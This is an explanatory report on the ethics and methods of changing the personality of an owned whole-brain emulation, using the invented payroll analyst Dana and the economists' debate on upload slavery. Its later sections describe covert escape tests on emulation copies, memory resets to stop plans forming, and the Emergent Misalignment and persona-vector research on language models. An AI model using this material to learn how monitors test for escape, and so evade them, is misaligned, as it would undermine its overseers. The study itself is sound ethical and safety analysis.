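# Changing the personality of an owned, uploaded worker: harm, consent, identity and protection

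## What is an owned digital worker, and what would it mean to change its personality?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a human mind as software. Engineers would scan a particular brain, build a computer model that copies its causal structure closely enough to work as that brain does, and run it. A person who exists in this form is an upload (some authors write "em" or "sim"), and the biological person whose brain was scanned is the scan subject. Nobody has made an upload, but Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a technical roadmap in *Whole brain emulation*, and they thought that copyable brains could have a substantial economic impact. Some of that impact would come from labour. An upload of a good accountant could do accounts, and whoever controlled the computer could sell the work. The same control would let the owner change the accountant's personality, for instance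 by making her more obedient or less easily bored.

### From a brain scan to a running person

Under Sandberg's (2014) definition of brain emulation in *Ethics of brain emulations*, engineers scan the structure of a particular brain at some chosen resolution and write a software model of its physiology. If the model is faithful enough and runs on suitable hardware, the program's processes will cause one another in essentially the way the scanned brain's did. Sandberg does not require a copy of every atom, but the model must include all the relevant functions at some level of description. The higher functions, which would include memory and character, are supposed to follow from those.

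An emulation differs from a good imitation because it reproduces the causal processes behind a person's behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The report classes the diary model as a simulation because it matches the person's outputs without the processes that produced them. By that standard, a chatbot trained on an employee's emails is not an upload of the employee, however closely it imitates their writing.

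Uploading a brain has three stages. While the brain is alive, researchers record the activity of its neurons. After death, they preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, image every section with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from one section to the next. Software does most of the tracing, and people correct its errors. This process destroys the brain and produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and their connections, adjust the numbers in those equations until the model's activity matches the recordings, and connect the model to a robotic or simulated body.

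Neuroscientists do not agree on how much detail the scan has to capture. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. While 70.5% agreed that the brain holds long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strengths of connections between neurons, the respondents reached no consensus on which specific features matter. Sandberg (2013) points out in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* that emulation would copy biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". An owner could therefore have a working upload without knowing which of its billions of parameters make it stubborn.

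The rest of this report assumes that a faithful emulation would be conscious and have the moral standing of a person, so its owner could wrong it. The main doubt, which *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) attributes to the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, is that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular hardware, for example on the way neurons convert signals back and forth between electrical and chemical form. A program on an ordinary computer might then copy every function at the level of neurons and feel nothing. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and reviving people, records the same division between those who think the right computation is enough and those who think the hardware must have the brain's own physical interactions.

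If the assumption holds, some operations that are routine for software could be done to a person. An owner could copy an upload and run a thousand of her at once, or pause her. Medical evidence suggests that stopping a brain's activity need not destroy the person. *Structural brain preservation*, a review of ways to preserve brains, cites a surgical procedure that cools patients until electrical activity in the brain stops, with no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Short-term memory may be more fragile because it probably depends on ongoing activity, though a saved file could in principle include that activity too.

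Saving an upload makes it possible to reset her, which means returning her to an earlier saved state and erasing everything she has lived through since. If someone ran her through a hard week and then restored Monday's file, she would have no memory of the week. An edit is a deliberate change to a running or stored upload that alters her traits, desires or values. Selection means choosing which copies to run without altering any of them, and it can also give an owner a more docile workforce.

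### How far emulation has come

The largest brain map so far is of a fly. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, made with the Janelia research campus and other partners. That nervous system has about 166,000 neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

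A map of a fly's brain is still some way from a running simulation of the fly. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of a virtual one that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain model with about 140,000 simplified neurons and roughly 50 million connections. Every 15 milliseconds the program passed sensory signals to the brain model and read the activity of a few output neurons, which steered ready-made controllers for the body. The model largely lacked learning, hormonal change and internal state. A living fly responds differently to the same stimulus depending on its hunger, arousal and recent experience. A model without these has little that someone could edit to change its temperament.

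The video also proved less than it seemed to. *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, in The Transmitter, reports that the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team attached a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and trained another network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked, so lifelike walking is poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceded that the company's model was not a full copy of a fly. After the September map led to a wave of online demonstrations in which virtual flies played video games and traded cryptocurrency, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". He explained that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength, their delay, or the electrical properties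 of the cells on either side.

The gap is far wider for the human brain. The largest piece imaged finely enough to see individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, which surgeons removed from an epilepsy patient. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at roughly 0.00007% of the whole brain. It contains about 16,000 cells, and people had checked and corrected 104 of them in the original release. Imaging an entire human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel at current speeds. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

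Recording brain activity is the worse bottleneck. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to distinguish single neurons and single spikes, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that this will never be possible for a human brain. Modellers would have to infer a human brain's behaviour from its structure, which nobody yet knows how to do.

Raw computing power is less of an obstacle. One group has run a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, at between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. But they estimated its wiring from brain scans with a resolution of three millimetres, so the model is as large as a human brain but doesn't reproduce any real person's connections. In November 2026 Stanford announced a plan to model the human brain using data that its scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative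 aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) calls the model a digital twin. Monitor's *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov*, a report in the Slovenian technology press, compares it to a large language model trained on brain activity instead of text. That would make it a simulation rather than an upload of a particular person.

### What an owner controls

Here, owning an upload means controlling her file and the hardware that runs it, and having the right or the power to keep what her work earns. Control of the file lets the owner copy, edit or delete her, while control of the hardware lets the owner decide whether and when she runs. Her earnings give the owner a motive to use these powers. A company that held the file but rented the computers would still be the owner as long as it decided what ran on them. This definition applies whether or not a court would recognise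 the arrangement. The law is unsettled, and a Gizmodo article on Sandberg's work listed ownership of brain scans among the disputes to expect.

An ordinary employer can pay, persuade, train, threaten or dismiss an employee, and all of these work through the employee's own judgement of what to do. An upload's owner can bypass that judgement. Sandberg, quoted by Chomanski, observes that anybody with access to the system could erase or change an upload's mental states, or copy her without her knowing. Chomanski asks the reader to imagine a device hidden in a person's body that lets somebody else change her personality, intelligence and moods by remote control, or kill her at the press of a button. An upload could be controlled in the same way through the computer she runs on, without an implant.

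Chomanski describes this condition as extreme vulnerability, using a definition from the political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, she can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. An upload's need for computer time fits this definition exactly. Chomanski adds that vulnerability comes in degrees, so an upload who could move her file to any of twenty independent hosts would be much less vulnerable than one with a single host. An owned upload cannot move to another host because she does not control her file.

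### Traits, desires and the case of Dana

Personality here means a person's traits, the ways of feeling, thinking and acting that stay fairly constant across situations and over years. Even flies have personality in a very thin sense. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that genetically identical fruit flies keep individual habits, such as a bias towards turning left or right, for days. Human traits are richer, and they are easy to confuse with other things an owner might want to change.

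A desire is for something in particular, such as a holiday or a way to quit. A value is a standard for judging what is worth wanting or doing, such as honesty or fairness. A mood is temporary, and a skill is something a person can do, whatever her inclinations. These are working definitions, not discoveries about the brain, and the boundaries can blur. For example, if an owner lifted a gloomy worker's mood every morning for ten years, it would be hard to tell this from a change of trait.

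An invented case illustrates the differences. Dana is a payroll analyst whose brain was scanned when she was 40. Her owner runs her as an upload and sells her work. She is good at the job. She also argues when a manager tells her to approve a payment she thinks is wrong, finds the month-end checks tedious, and wants to leave.

Dana's owner starts by making her less assertive. She still notices the doubtful payment and may still mention it, but she gives way when the manager insists. Next, the owner makes her more tolerant of monotony, so that she can check ten thousand records without getting restless. Her skills have not changed, because she knows no more about payroll than before. Last, the owner removes her wish to leave. Strictly speaking, this changes a desire and not her personality, but the owner does it by the same means and for similar reasons. It may also leave her values unchanged,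 since she could still believe that everyone should be free to quit a job but not want to quit hers.

An owner may edit an upload for compliance, meant to make her obey more readily or resist less, or for productivity, meant to get more or better work out of her. Making Dana less assertive is a compliance edit. Making her tolerant of monotony serves both purposes, because a worker who is not bored can keep up careful work for longer and has less to complain about. Removing her wish to leave benefits the owner even though she cannot go anywhere without the owner's permission, because it takes away her reason to ask, bargain, stall or do the job badly in the hope of leaving.

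Dana's memories stay intact throughout. She remembers arguing with her manager and how dull she used to find the checks. She also remembers asking to leave and can still explain why she asked.

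## How could an owner change an upload's personality?

Dana's owner could get a more obedient payroll analyst by running a different upload and leaving Dana's file unchanged. At the other extreme, the owner could rewrite the connections between her neurons. The methods between these two differ in how much the owner must know about the brain and in whether they change a person who already exists. Nobody has an upload to test them on, so the case that each would work rests partly on forecasts by economists and philosophers and partly on trials in which doctors and therapists changed the traits of living people.

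| Method | What the owner must understand | What changes | Does it change an existing person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | How each candidate behaves | Which minds run | No |
| Reset | Which saved states work well | Recent memories, mood and fatigue | Her traits stay the same unless they had shifted since the save |
| Reward, punishment and persuasion | Ordinary psychology | What she has learned, through her own experience | Yes, usually slowly |
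| Simulated drugs | Which chemical systems affect a trait | Signalling across the whole brain | Yes, at least while the drug runs |
| Simulated stimulation or lesions | Which regions or cell types affect a trait | The activity of chosen neurons | Yes |
| Changes to connection strengths | Which connections matter, or how to test guesses | The stored structure of her brain | Yes, and the change lasts |

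### Choosing and resetting copies

An owner could start selecting for personality by choosing whose brain to scan. Writing for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan expected that humans would at first control which brains get copied, and an owner with that power could pass over anyone likely to argue. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an economy in which uploads do most of the work, Hanson (2016) expected most wages to go to copies of about a thousand people. They would tend to be conscientious, agreeable and hard to upset, because people like that get more done.

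Shulman (2010) pointed out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that every copy of a saved file starts with the same motives and loyalties. An owner could therefore test Dana's file by starting a hundred copies of her, giving them psychological tests, putting them in staged situations and watching their software as they respond. If eighty of them accept a fake offer to smuggle their files to a rival's server, the stored Dana would probably accept a real one. The owner can then run someone else, or run Dana only where no such offer could reach her.

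A worker who suspects they are being tested can behave well for as long as the suspicion lasts. Hanson expects uploads to know that they sometimes live in simulations they cannot tell from reality, and so to be especially loyal in unusual situations. This would make them obey the owner without changing their character, but it would also make the tests less informative.

Repeated selection can add up to a large change. Shulman imagined trying different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, testing the results, copying the best performers to make the next generation and deleting the rest. His main aim was higher productivity, but he thought the same methods could produce workers with trusted motivations. The owner doesn't need to understand how the brain works, because in each round the copies have ordinary experiences and the owner then chooses among them. After fifty rounds,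 the surviving Dana might be far more deferential than the woman whose brain the engineers scanned, even though nobody had edited her file. She would have lived through all the training that changed her.

An owner could also use saved files to keep a worker permanently fresh. People's output varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom, so Shulman suggested saving an emulation's state regularly and finding the moment at which it worked best. For each short task, the owner would start a copy from that moment, collect its work and delete the copy. For a longer job, the owner would have one copy read the background material, save that copy's state, and start new copies from it. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

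The same routine stops a worker's values from drifting. Copies with different experiences might otherwise come to want different things, but a copy that runs for only a few hours has little time to change her mind. If Dana's owner reset her to Monday morning every evening, she would stay as assertive as before and would object to the doubtful payment each time she saw it. But she would not remember earlier arguments with her manager, which might otherwise have led her to decide to leave.

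Constant resets keep a worker from building on what she learns each day. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that relying on short-lived copies of one central version would greatly reduce innovation. Copies who adapt to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. Shulman was also writing about groups of copies who accept deletion for the sake of shared aims, and he expected self-interested copies to prefer escape. Dana has not volunteered, so her owner would have to hide the coming deletion from her or make sure she could not prevent it.

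### Reward, punishment and persuasion

An owner can also try to change Dana's personality through what she senses and learns. The owner could give her pleasant virtual surroundings after a quiet week and unpleasant ones after an argument. A manager could explain to her, patiently and perhaps truthfully, why the payment was legitimate. Employers already understand people well enough to do this, but an upload's owner has the large added advantage of being able to rehearse. If Shulman's method of trying lessons on many copies works for teaching, it should work for persuasion too. The owner could try five hundred speeches on five hundred copies of Dana, then use the most effective speech on the copy that will do the work.

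The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, shows how much an owner might influence an upload's behavior without editing it. It is written as an encyclopedia article about Miguel Acevedo, whose brain scan was the first that could be run. He was scanned before people understood what could happen to uploads, so he wakes in a good mood and wants to know what his task is, whereas most later uploads wake in a panic. His operators find by experiment that he cooperates best when they tell him the year is 2033. An earlier date makes him suspicious of how good his simulated surroundings are, and a much later one makes him ask awkward questions about what has happened to the world. Since every run starts from the same file, he meets each job with the same enthusiasm. The story is fiction and can't show how real uploads would behave, but its operators use only powers that anyone controlling the file and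 the computer would have.

Psychotherapy provides the best evidence that experience and instruction can shift adult traits within months. *A Systematic Review of Personality Trait Change Through Intervention* (Roberts et al., 2017) pooled 207 studies, in which trait scores changed by about 0.37 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) over an average of 24 weeks. The largest change was in emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious, low and easily upset).

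A later randomised trial, *Negative and Positive Affect Regulation in a Transdiagnostic Internet-Based Protocol*, found effects of a similar size from online therapy for emotional disorders. By the end, the groups given two versions of the therapy scored 0.61 and 0.47 standard deviations lower on neuroticism than people on a waiting list, and 0.46 and 0.48 higher on extraversion, the tendency to be sociable, energetic and assertive.

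These changes are useful for a patient but modest for an owner who wants a different kind of worker. The patients also rated themselves, and people on a waiting list know that they have had no treatment, so hope may explain part of the gap. More importantly, the patients wanted to change and their therapists were trying to help them feel better, so the results don't show how well the same techniques would make an unwilling person obedient.

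### Simulated drugs

An owner could imitate a drug's effect on an upload by changing the numbers that govern chemical signalling throughout the model. For example, SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, slow the removal of serotonin, a chemical messenger, from the gaps between neurons. The owner could lower the upload's removal rate everywhere at once. The owner would need to know that serotonin affects anxiety, but not which of Dana's neurons make her anxious.

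A simulated antidepressant that acts on serotonin works only if the emulation includes serotonin. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) counts chemical messengers among the many details that would make an emulation more faithful but more expensive to run. A cheaper emulation that treated each connection as a single fixed number would give the drug nothing to act on.

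Bostrom thought it would be easy to adjust how good or bad an upload feels, using the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. He therefore warned against judging uploaded workers' happiness from their working conditions, in a passage reproduced in Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun* (2017). A better mood might make Dana complain less today, but to make her reliably less assertive, the owner would have to change a trait or keep giving her the digital drug indefinitely.

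Tang and colleagues tested whether an antidepressant changes traits as well as mood in *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009). They gave 180 people with major depression either the SSRI paroxetine or a placebo, and measured their depression, neuroticism and extraversion at the start and after eight weeks. According to Psychiatric News' *SSRIs Produce Positive Changes in Two Personality Traits*, depression fell 75% as much in the placebo group as in the drug group, but the placebo group's traits hardly changed. Among patients whose depression improved equally, those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism as those on placebo, and 3.5 times as much in extraversion.

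Neuroticism questionnaires may partly measure low spirits, in which case any drug that lifts spirits would seem to change personality. A later analysis, *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms*, checked this by adjusting for three measures of psychological symptoms at once. Paroxetine still reduced neuroticism more than placebo did (p = 0.01, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up in about one in a hundred such trials if the drug had no effect). So the drug probably changed something more lasting than a passing mood, at least in people with depression.

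The effect has not shown up clearly in healthy people. In *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues (2012) gave 80 healthy adults, each with a parent or sibling who had suffered from depression, four weeks of either escitalopram, another SSRI, or a placebo. Neuroticism did not fall significantly on either of two questionnaires. Agreeableness would interest an owner more, because standard questionnaires count willingness to comply as part of it. It rose by 2.4 points in the drug group and fell by 1.3 in the placebo group, from a starting average of about 126. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of traits they had tested.

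Dana is bored and argumentative but not depressed, so the trial in healthy volunteers is the better guide to how a simulated SSRI would affect her. It suggests the drug would change her little, but the trial was small and short and used a moderate dose. An owner could simulate a much higher dose, since an upload has no liver or heart to damage and the owner can delete any copy that reacts badly. Shulman imagined similar experiments, using software changes that imitate drugs, neurosurgery or altered genes. He expected most of these changes to leave the emulation mentally ill or less able to think, and a few to raise productivity.

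### Stimulation, lesions and changed connections

Doctors already treat some brain disorders by stimulating small regions through implanted electrodes. In an emulation, the owner could do the equivalent without surgery by adding a current to the equations for chosen neurons, and could imitate a lesion by setting their output to zero. The owner could target neurons scattered across the whole brain and undo the change by deleting a line of code, although things Dana learned in the meantime might remain.

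Linssen and Koene describe a finer-grained tool. The operator of a running emulation could replace every neuron of one type with a different version from a library, one brain region at a time, and switch versions as the work changes. They mention this mainly as a way to trade accuracy against cost, but some modifications might also raise intelligence. They also mention the possibility of wireheading, or directly stimulating the brain's reward centre, which an owner might use to make dull checks feel satisfying. To use any of these tools to make Dana obedient, the owner would need an accurate map of which regions or cell types affect which traits in Dana's particular brain.

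Changing the strengths of individual connections would be the most powerful method and the hardest to target. If long-term memory is stored mainly in these connections, as most of the neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues agreed, then Dana's habits and attachments may well be stored there too. An owner who could not tell which of her trillions of connections make her stubborn could still search for them by trial and error. A program would alter some connections in a copy, run her through staged disputes, score how quickly she gave way and how well she still did payroll, keep the changes that helped and try again. The owner would not need to understand what the connections do, but the search would discard a very large number of copies.

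Hanson doubts that any such search would get far. He assumes that when the first emulations run, people will still understand brains poorly and be unable to reorganise them usefully "beyond a limited set of tweaks". His forecast still allows for about a thousand useful tweaks. He thinks the brain's design is so complex that uploads are unlikely to lose any major human capacity altogether, but he expects some inclinations to weaken, such as interest in art, sex or parenting.

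If Hanson is right, making Dana more tolerant of monotony is much more plausible than removing her wish to leave. The first change would weaken an inclination that already varies widely between people. The wish is harder to change because it depends on what she remembers and believes. After the edit, she would still know that the work is dull and think that people should be free to quit, so she could reason her way back to the same wish. The owner would have to repeat the edit, reset her before she got that far, or change those memories and beliefs too.

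### Emma, a story that combines the methods

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, show how a developer might use nearly all of these methods on one emulation. In their story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma. OpenMind scans the brains of thousands of volunteers and sets many of Emma's parameters to the average across them, so she is a composite and not an upload of any one person. At first the result is barely coherent. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, Emma is in something like a dream or a psychosis, and she needs about another million years before she thinks clearly.

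OpenMind then tests her by secretly putting her in situations where her own values conflict with human interests, often letting her believe that she has escaped into the real world. When she chooses wrongly, the company erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. It erases her memory regularly even when she behaves well, so that she can't develop a plan.

To make her productive, OpenMind next rolls her back to earlier states so that she doesn't have to sleep or work past her prime, and it looks for the best starting state for each kind of task. For much office work, she does best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday. OpenMind also has her split problems into parts and hand them to copies that exist only long enough to solve them.

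The direct edits come later and are mostly automated. When a human overseer flags a pattern of thought or behaviour, software changes Emma's neural parameters to remove it while trying to preserve her useful qualities. Her brain activity suggests that the changes work partly by making her feel stress or fear whenever the unwanted thought comes up, until she stops thinking it. The process also makes her hold her new values deeply, as if they were her own. OpenMind checks that these values survive betrayal and bereavement, and adjusts her further when they don't. Finally, it gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her values, which blocks the way Dana might recover her wish to leave.

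Emma experiences about ten million years during this stage, which takes just under two calendar years. OpenMind then rents her out for limited tasks while it tests many copies of her for a combined ten billion more years of experience. After that, it sells her everywhere, with special editions for armies and totalitarian governments.

Bradley and Saad built Emma's story to bring many possible wrongs together in one life, not to forecast how developers will usually treat emulations. Dana comes to her owner with forty years of life behind her, but when Emma's story begins there is no established person to change, and OpenMind shapes her character as it assembles her. Once Emma can think coherently, however, she too is someone whose values other people are rewriting, and the same tools would work on an upload of a single person.

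### Can an owner change one trait alone?

OpenMind's software can remove a pattern of thought and leave everything else as it was. Bradley and Saad doubt that this would be easy. They argue that disabling an emulation's capacity for pain would probably damage her ability to function, and compare the task to preventing a human from entering one psychological state while leaving the rest of her psychology intact.

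The drug trials support their doubt, because no treatment in them changed only one trait. In *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, Weiss and colleagues (2023) compared therapy using psilocybin, a psychedelic, with an SSRI as treatments for depression. Six weeks after the first assessment, patients in both groups were less neurotic, less disagreeable, less impulsive and more open to new ideas and experiences. Neuroticism fell by an estimated 0.63 with psilocybin and 0.38 with the SSRI, and disagreeableness fell almost as much, by 0.47 and 0.26. Neither group received only a placebo, so recovery from depression may explain part of these changes.

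Some side effects would work against an owner. Paroxetine made Tang's patients less neurotic but also more extraverted, and assertiveness is part of extraversion. If Dana worried less about her manager's opinion, she might argue more. Knorr and colleagues mention a small experiment in which two weeks of an SSRI raised healthy volunteers' self-directedness, roughly their sense of control over their own lives, which is nearly the opposite of what a compliance edit is meant to do.

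Hanson also expects side effects for a more general reason. He sees no reason to think that values can be neatly separated from the rest of a large mind that grew by adapting to many circumstances. He suspects that Shulman pictures them as something like a small file, which an engineer could swap without disturbing anything else. He adds that genetic and cultural evolution have long been fitting human minds to work in loyal teams. If people could be more loyal without losing anything else, they probably would be already, so increasing their loyalty further is likely to reduce something else, such as mental agility. This argument is weaker against edits that serve only the owner. Evolution did not select for people who never tire of payroll checks, so some changes of that kind may have few side effects even though they never evolved.

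Language models offer a rough comparison, because engineers can edit them directly and nobody designed their traits one by one. *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal activity when it showed a trait with its activity when it did not, and extracted a direction that corresponded to the trait. Adding that direction strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened it. One of the traits was sycophancy, a habit of flattering and agreeing with the user, which is close to what Dana's owner wants. Suppressing a trait this way in a finished model could also lower its general ability, though applying the method during training did less damage. Bradley and Saad cite a more worrying result, *Emergent Misalignment* by Betley and colleagues (2025). The researchers trained the model GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. It then gave harmful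 or hostile answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The broader change did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so it seems to have depended on the apparent motive for writing the code and not only on the code itself. Brains may not work like this, but the result gives an owner reason to worry that training Dana to approve doubtful payments would also change how she behaves in other situations.

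An owner could look for such side effects by testing copies before and after an edit. Linssen and Koene propose a broad set of tests to compare an emulation with the original person, covering memory, planning, language, social understanding and specific personal memories. They admit that no agreed set exists and that nobody knows what scores would be good enough. They also expect uploading itself to shift a person's personality, needs and goals. To separate those shifts from the effects of a later edit, the owner would need to test Dana soon after she first woke. The tests would still detect only changes that someone thought to measure. For example, a payroll exercise that checks whether she still catches errors would miss that she had stopped caring about her friends.

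## Would owners gain from more compliant workers?

Edits cost money, and a more obedient payroll analyst may also be worse at the job. In the summer of 2016, the economists Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson argued on their blogs about whether a market in uploads would favour docile workers. They drew on economic theory, the history of slavery and the ways employers motivate people today. Psychologists' data on personality and job performance are also relevant.

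### Caplan's case for docility

Caplan expected a large majority of uploads to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argued that humans evolved to feel sympathy for one another because it helped them cooperate, and that they feel much less for anything they do not see as human. He therefore expected the public and the law to give uploads little protection, leaving owners free to do whatever was profitable. Owners could begin by copying what Caplan (2016) called the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Caplan doubts that uploads would be conscious, so he thought this would be a great outcome for humanity, but if they are conscious, the outcome he forecast is mass slavery.

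Past slaveholders often mixed threats with rewards, and Caplan thinks they did so because they didn't know how much each slave could produce. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine slaves in ten. With uploads, the owner could start a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and see what they achieved. The owner could then demand the same from every other copy and torture any that fell short. When Hanson objected that pain motivates only routine physical work, Caplan replied that the research on this covers workers who are free to quit. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, feared execution and reached their goal quickly. This is only one case, and the scientists may have had motives besides fear.

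Owners would not need to threaten docile workers. Caplan notes that slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to be made docile, and he thinks emulation would achieve the same result faster. But this is in tension with his claim that threats would work very well on uploads. If Dana's owner could frighten every copy of her into full effort with almost no trouble, editing her to be compliant would gain the owner very little. The edit would be most useful where threats fail, either because the owner cannot tell whether she is doing her best or because she works badly when afraid.

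### Hanson's four packages of control

Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, divides the ownership of a person into rights over her pain, her actions and her income. He describes four packages, or ways of allocating those rights:

- **Full control.** The owner dictates what the worker does and threatens her with pain, as masters did on galleys, in mines and in cotton fields.
- **Mixed control.** The worker decides many details of the job, rarely suffers pain, and keeps some of the income or gains status. This was more common for domestic slaves, for complex jobs, and where slaves had good chances to escape or do damage.
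- **Debt.** The worker owes a fixed sum or a share of her earnings, and otherwise mostly chooses her own job and home.
- **Ransom.** The owner sells the rights back to the worker or her associates. They often pay with a loan from someone better able to motivate and monitor her.

Under full control, Dana's owner might punish her whenever she questioned a manager. Under mixed control, she might run the month-end checks her own way and keep a bonus for the errors she caught. Under debt, she might owe the owner $20,000 a year and find her own clients. Under ransom, her old colleagues might borrow the money to buy her file, and she would repay them from her wages.

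Hanson thinks the best package depends on the job. Full control can work when the task is simple and easy to watch. In a complex job, the worker knows things the owner does not, and an owner who dictates every step loses the benefit of her judgement. Hanson expects most uploads to have complex jobs in which motivation and sabotage matter even more than they do now, though he concedes that monitoring workers and preventing escapes would be easier. He concludes that mixed control or debt would usually beat full control. Free people can take on debts too, so owners would gain little from slavery. In his book, Hanson adds that uploads would earn such low wages that owning them would bring little profit.

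Monitoring might also be harder than either economist assumed. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that a human owner who checked on fast uploads once a day might be checking on them only once every three or four years of their lives. The owner would need other uploads to oversee them, and would then have to make sure the overseers were loyal.

### What the history of slavery can settle

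Hanson argued that neither slave buyers nor modern employers put much emphasis on docility. His evidence about slave buyers is weak, and he admits that he found no data on docility itself. Buyers in the American South paid more for men, for people with artisan skills, and for a guarantee that the person was not sick and would not run away. The guarantee counts somewhat against him, because a compliance edit is meant partly to stop workers from running away. Buyers also paid less for people whose owners had chosen to sell them than for people whose owners had been forced to sell. They may have suspected a hidden fault, such as defiance, in the people whose owners had chosen to sell.

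Hanson also understated how common slavery was, putting slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, corrected this to at least 25% in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hanson suggested two possible reasons why plantation owners did not convert slavery into debt: credit markets may have failed, or full control may have been especially productive on plantations. He found the second more plausible. Hansen's reply strengthens it somewhat, because he pointed out that well-developed credit markets financed the purchase of slaves, although those lenders might not have lent to slaves. Full control may therefore have been profitable in a large industry where the work, like some of Dana's month-end checks, was routine and its output easy to measure.

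Dana's judgement about doubtful payments is harder to measure. John Hare, a reader who commented on Caplan's post, once employed a man on work release from prison. The man could not risk disagreeing with him, because any complaint would have sent him back. He got less done than when he later worked for Hare as a free man. This is one employer's recollection, and the man may have improved with practice. But Dana's owner would face a similar risk if she became more compliant, since her objections sometimes save the client money.

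The largest gap in the historical evidence is that no slaveholder could directly edit what a slave wanted. In *Book Review*, a review of Hanson's book, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2016) imagined employers who keep their uploads on simulated stimulants and control each worker's reward centre. Such workers might never want to think about anything except the current task. Hanson's main economic objection to slavery is that it hurts motivation, and these edits might remove that problem.

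Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, replied that these edits would also remove useful habits. Breaks improve people's work for reasons largely unrelated to motivation. People whose minds wander can notice hidden problems and opportunities, and workers who attend only to their task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. This is a good argument against making Dana think about nothing but payroll, but a weaker one against an edit that leaves her breaks, curiosity and friendships alone and makes her slightly less likely to refuse an order.

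Hanson, in *My Caplan Turing Test*, also argued that docility would be a top priority only if uploads rebelled often and at great cost. Slaves would then be a worse bargain than free workers, either because they rebelled or because extreme docility made them worse at creative or careful work. That comparison is useful to a client choosing whom to hire, but Dana's owner faces a different choice because a free Dana would keep her own earnings. The owner could rent the hardware to a free upload instead, but Dana's file would then earn the owner nothing. An owner might therefore prefer a compliant Dana even if a free Dana would do better work.

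### Which traits go with good work

In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson says he and Caplan agree that competition would favour the most productive combination of people, mental tweaks and training. They disagree about what that combination looks like. Hanson says the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots.

Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: conscientiousness, agreeableness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. Hanson found that researchers group docility with being submissive, dependent and pliant. People who score high on this group of traits tend to be more neurotic, more agreeable and less open.

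*Big five personality traits and performance* (Zell and Lesick, 2021) combined 54 meta-analyses. Conscientiousness had a correlation of 0.20 with job performance, so a worker one standard deviation more conscientious than average would be expected to perform about 0.2 standard deviations better. Neuroticism had a correlation of −0.15 with job performance. Agreeableness and openness had correlations of 0.10 and 0.13 with overall performance, which included academic results. Of the three traits that go with docility, only higher agreeableness is linked to better performance.

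Conscientiousness looks like the better target for an owner. In 2019 the psychologists Michael Wilmot and Deniz Ones reviewed a century of research on it. The University of Minnesota's *Conscientiousness is top personality predictor of positive career and work-related outcomes* reports that the trait helps most when people pursue conventional goals through persistence in predictable surroundings. Month-end checks fit that description. The trait also involves some obedience. The University of Toronto's *Being conscientious is one of the strongest predictors of success* defines it as including rule-following, and quotes Wilmot as saying that it predicts an absence of counterproductive behaviour "really well".

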